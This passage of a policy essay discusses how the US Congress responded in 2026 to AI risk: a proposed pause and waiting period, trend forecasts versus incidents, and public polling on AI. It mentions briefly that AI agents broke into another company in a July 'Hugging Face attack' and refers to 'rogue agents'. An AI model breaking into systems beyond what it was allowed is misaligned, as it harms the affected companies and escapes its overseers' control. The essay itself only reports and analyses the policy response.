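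The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) objected in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wanted the United States to pause AI research first and then negotiate. Johnson would presumably reject that plan, but the two men agree that America can't slow down for long alone.

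Amodei presented the waiting period as a first step, and a company that sets up procedures for a 14-day wait could later lengthen it. But the wait is little evidence of whether he believes his own warning, because a company that expected no danger could also accept it.

### Curves or incidents

METR had been publishing its trend line since 2025, but that alone had not led Congress to make a major push for safeguards. The official statements quoted here don't mention a doubling time.

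Members of both parties cite incidents when they explain their positions. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill in response to the Hugging Face attack. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack when they announced a bill on standards for AI agents. Even Schiff mentioned rogue agents alongside the speed of progress. Solender observes that the parties in Congress tend to cooperate after crises, as they did after the pandemic.

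The attack took place in July, but Solender dates the new wave of bipartisan efforts to the week in September after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. The incident gave members a concrete example to cite, while the insiders' warnings seem to have made the subject urgent. The two influences are hard to separate because the insiders were partly reacting to the incidents.

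Policymakers can react to an incident without agreeing on a forecast, because anyone can see that agents broke into another company. But waiting for incidents carries the risk Britain faced in March 2020, when the number of cases was small until shortly before it became overwhelming. Congress could learn from the Hugging Face attack with little harm done because the agents caused so little damage. If the first widely noticed incident had involved a power grid or a hospital network, the same approach would have led to much more harm.

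The public's reasons are less clear. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", which is a judgement of the pace rather than a prediction that it will continue. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), candidates had campaigned on job losses, rising electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of runaway AI could have given the same answer.
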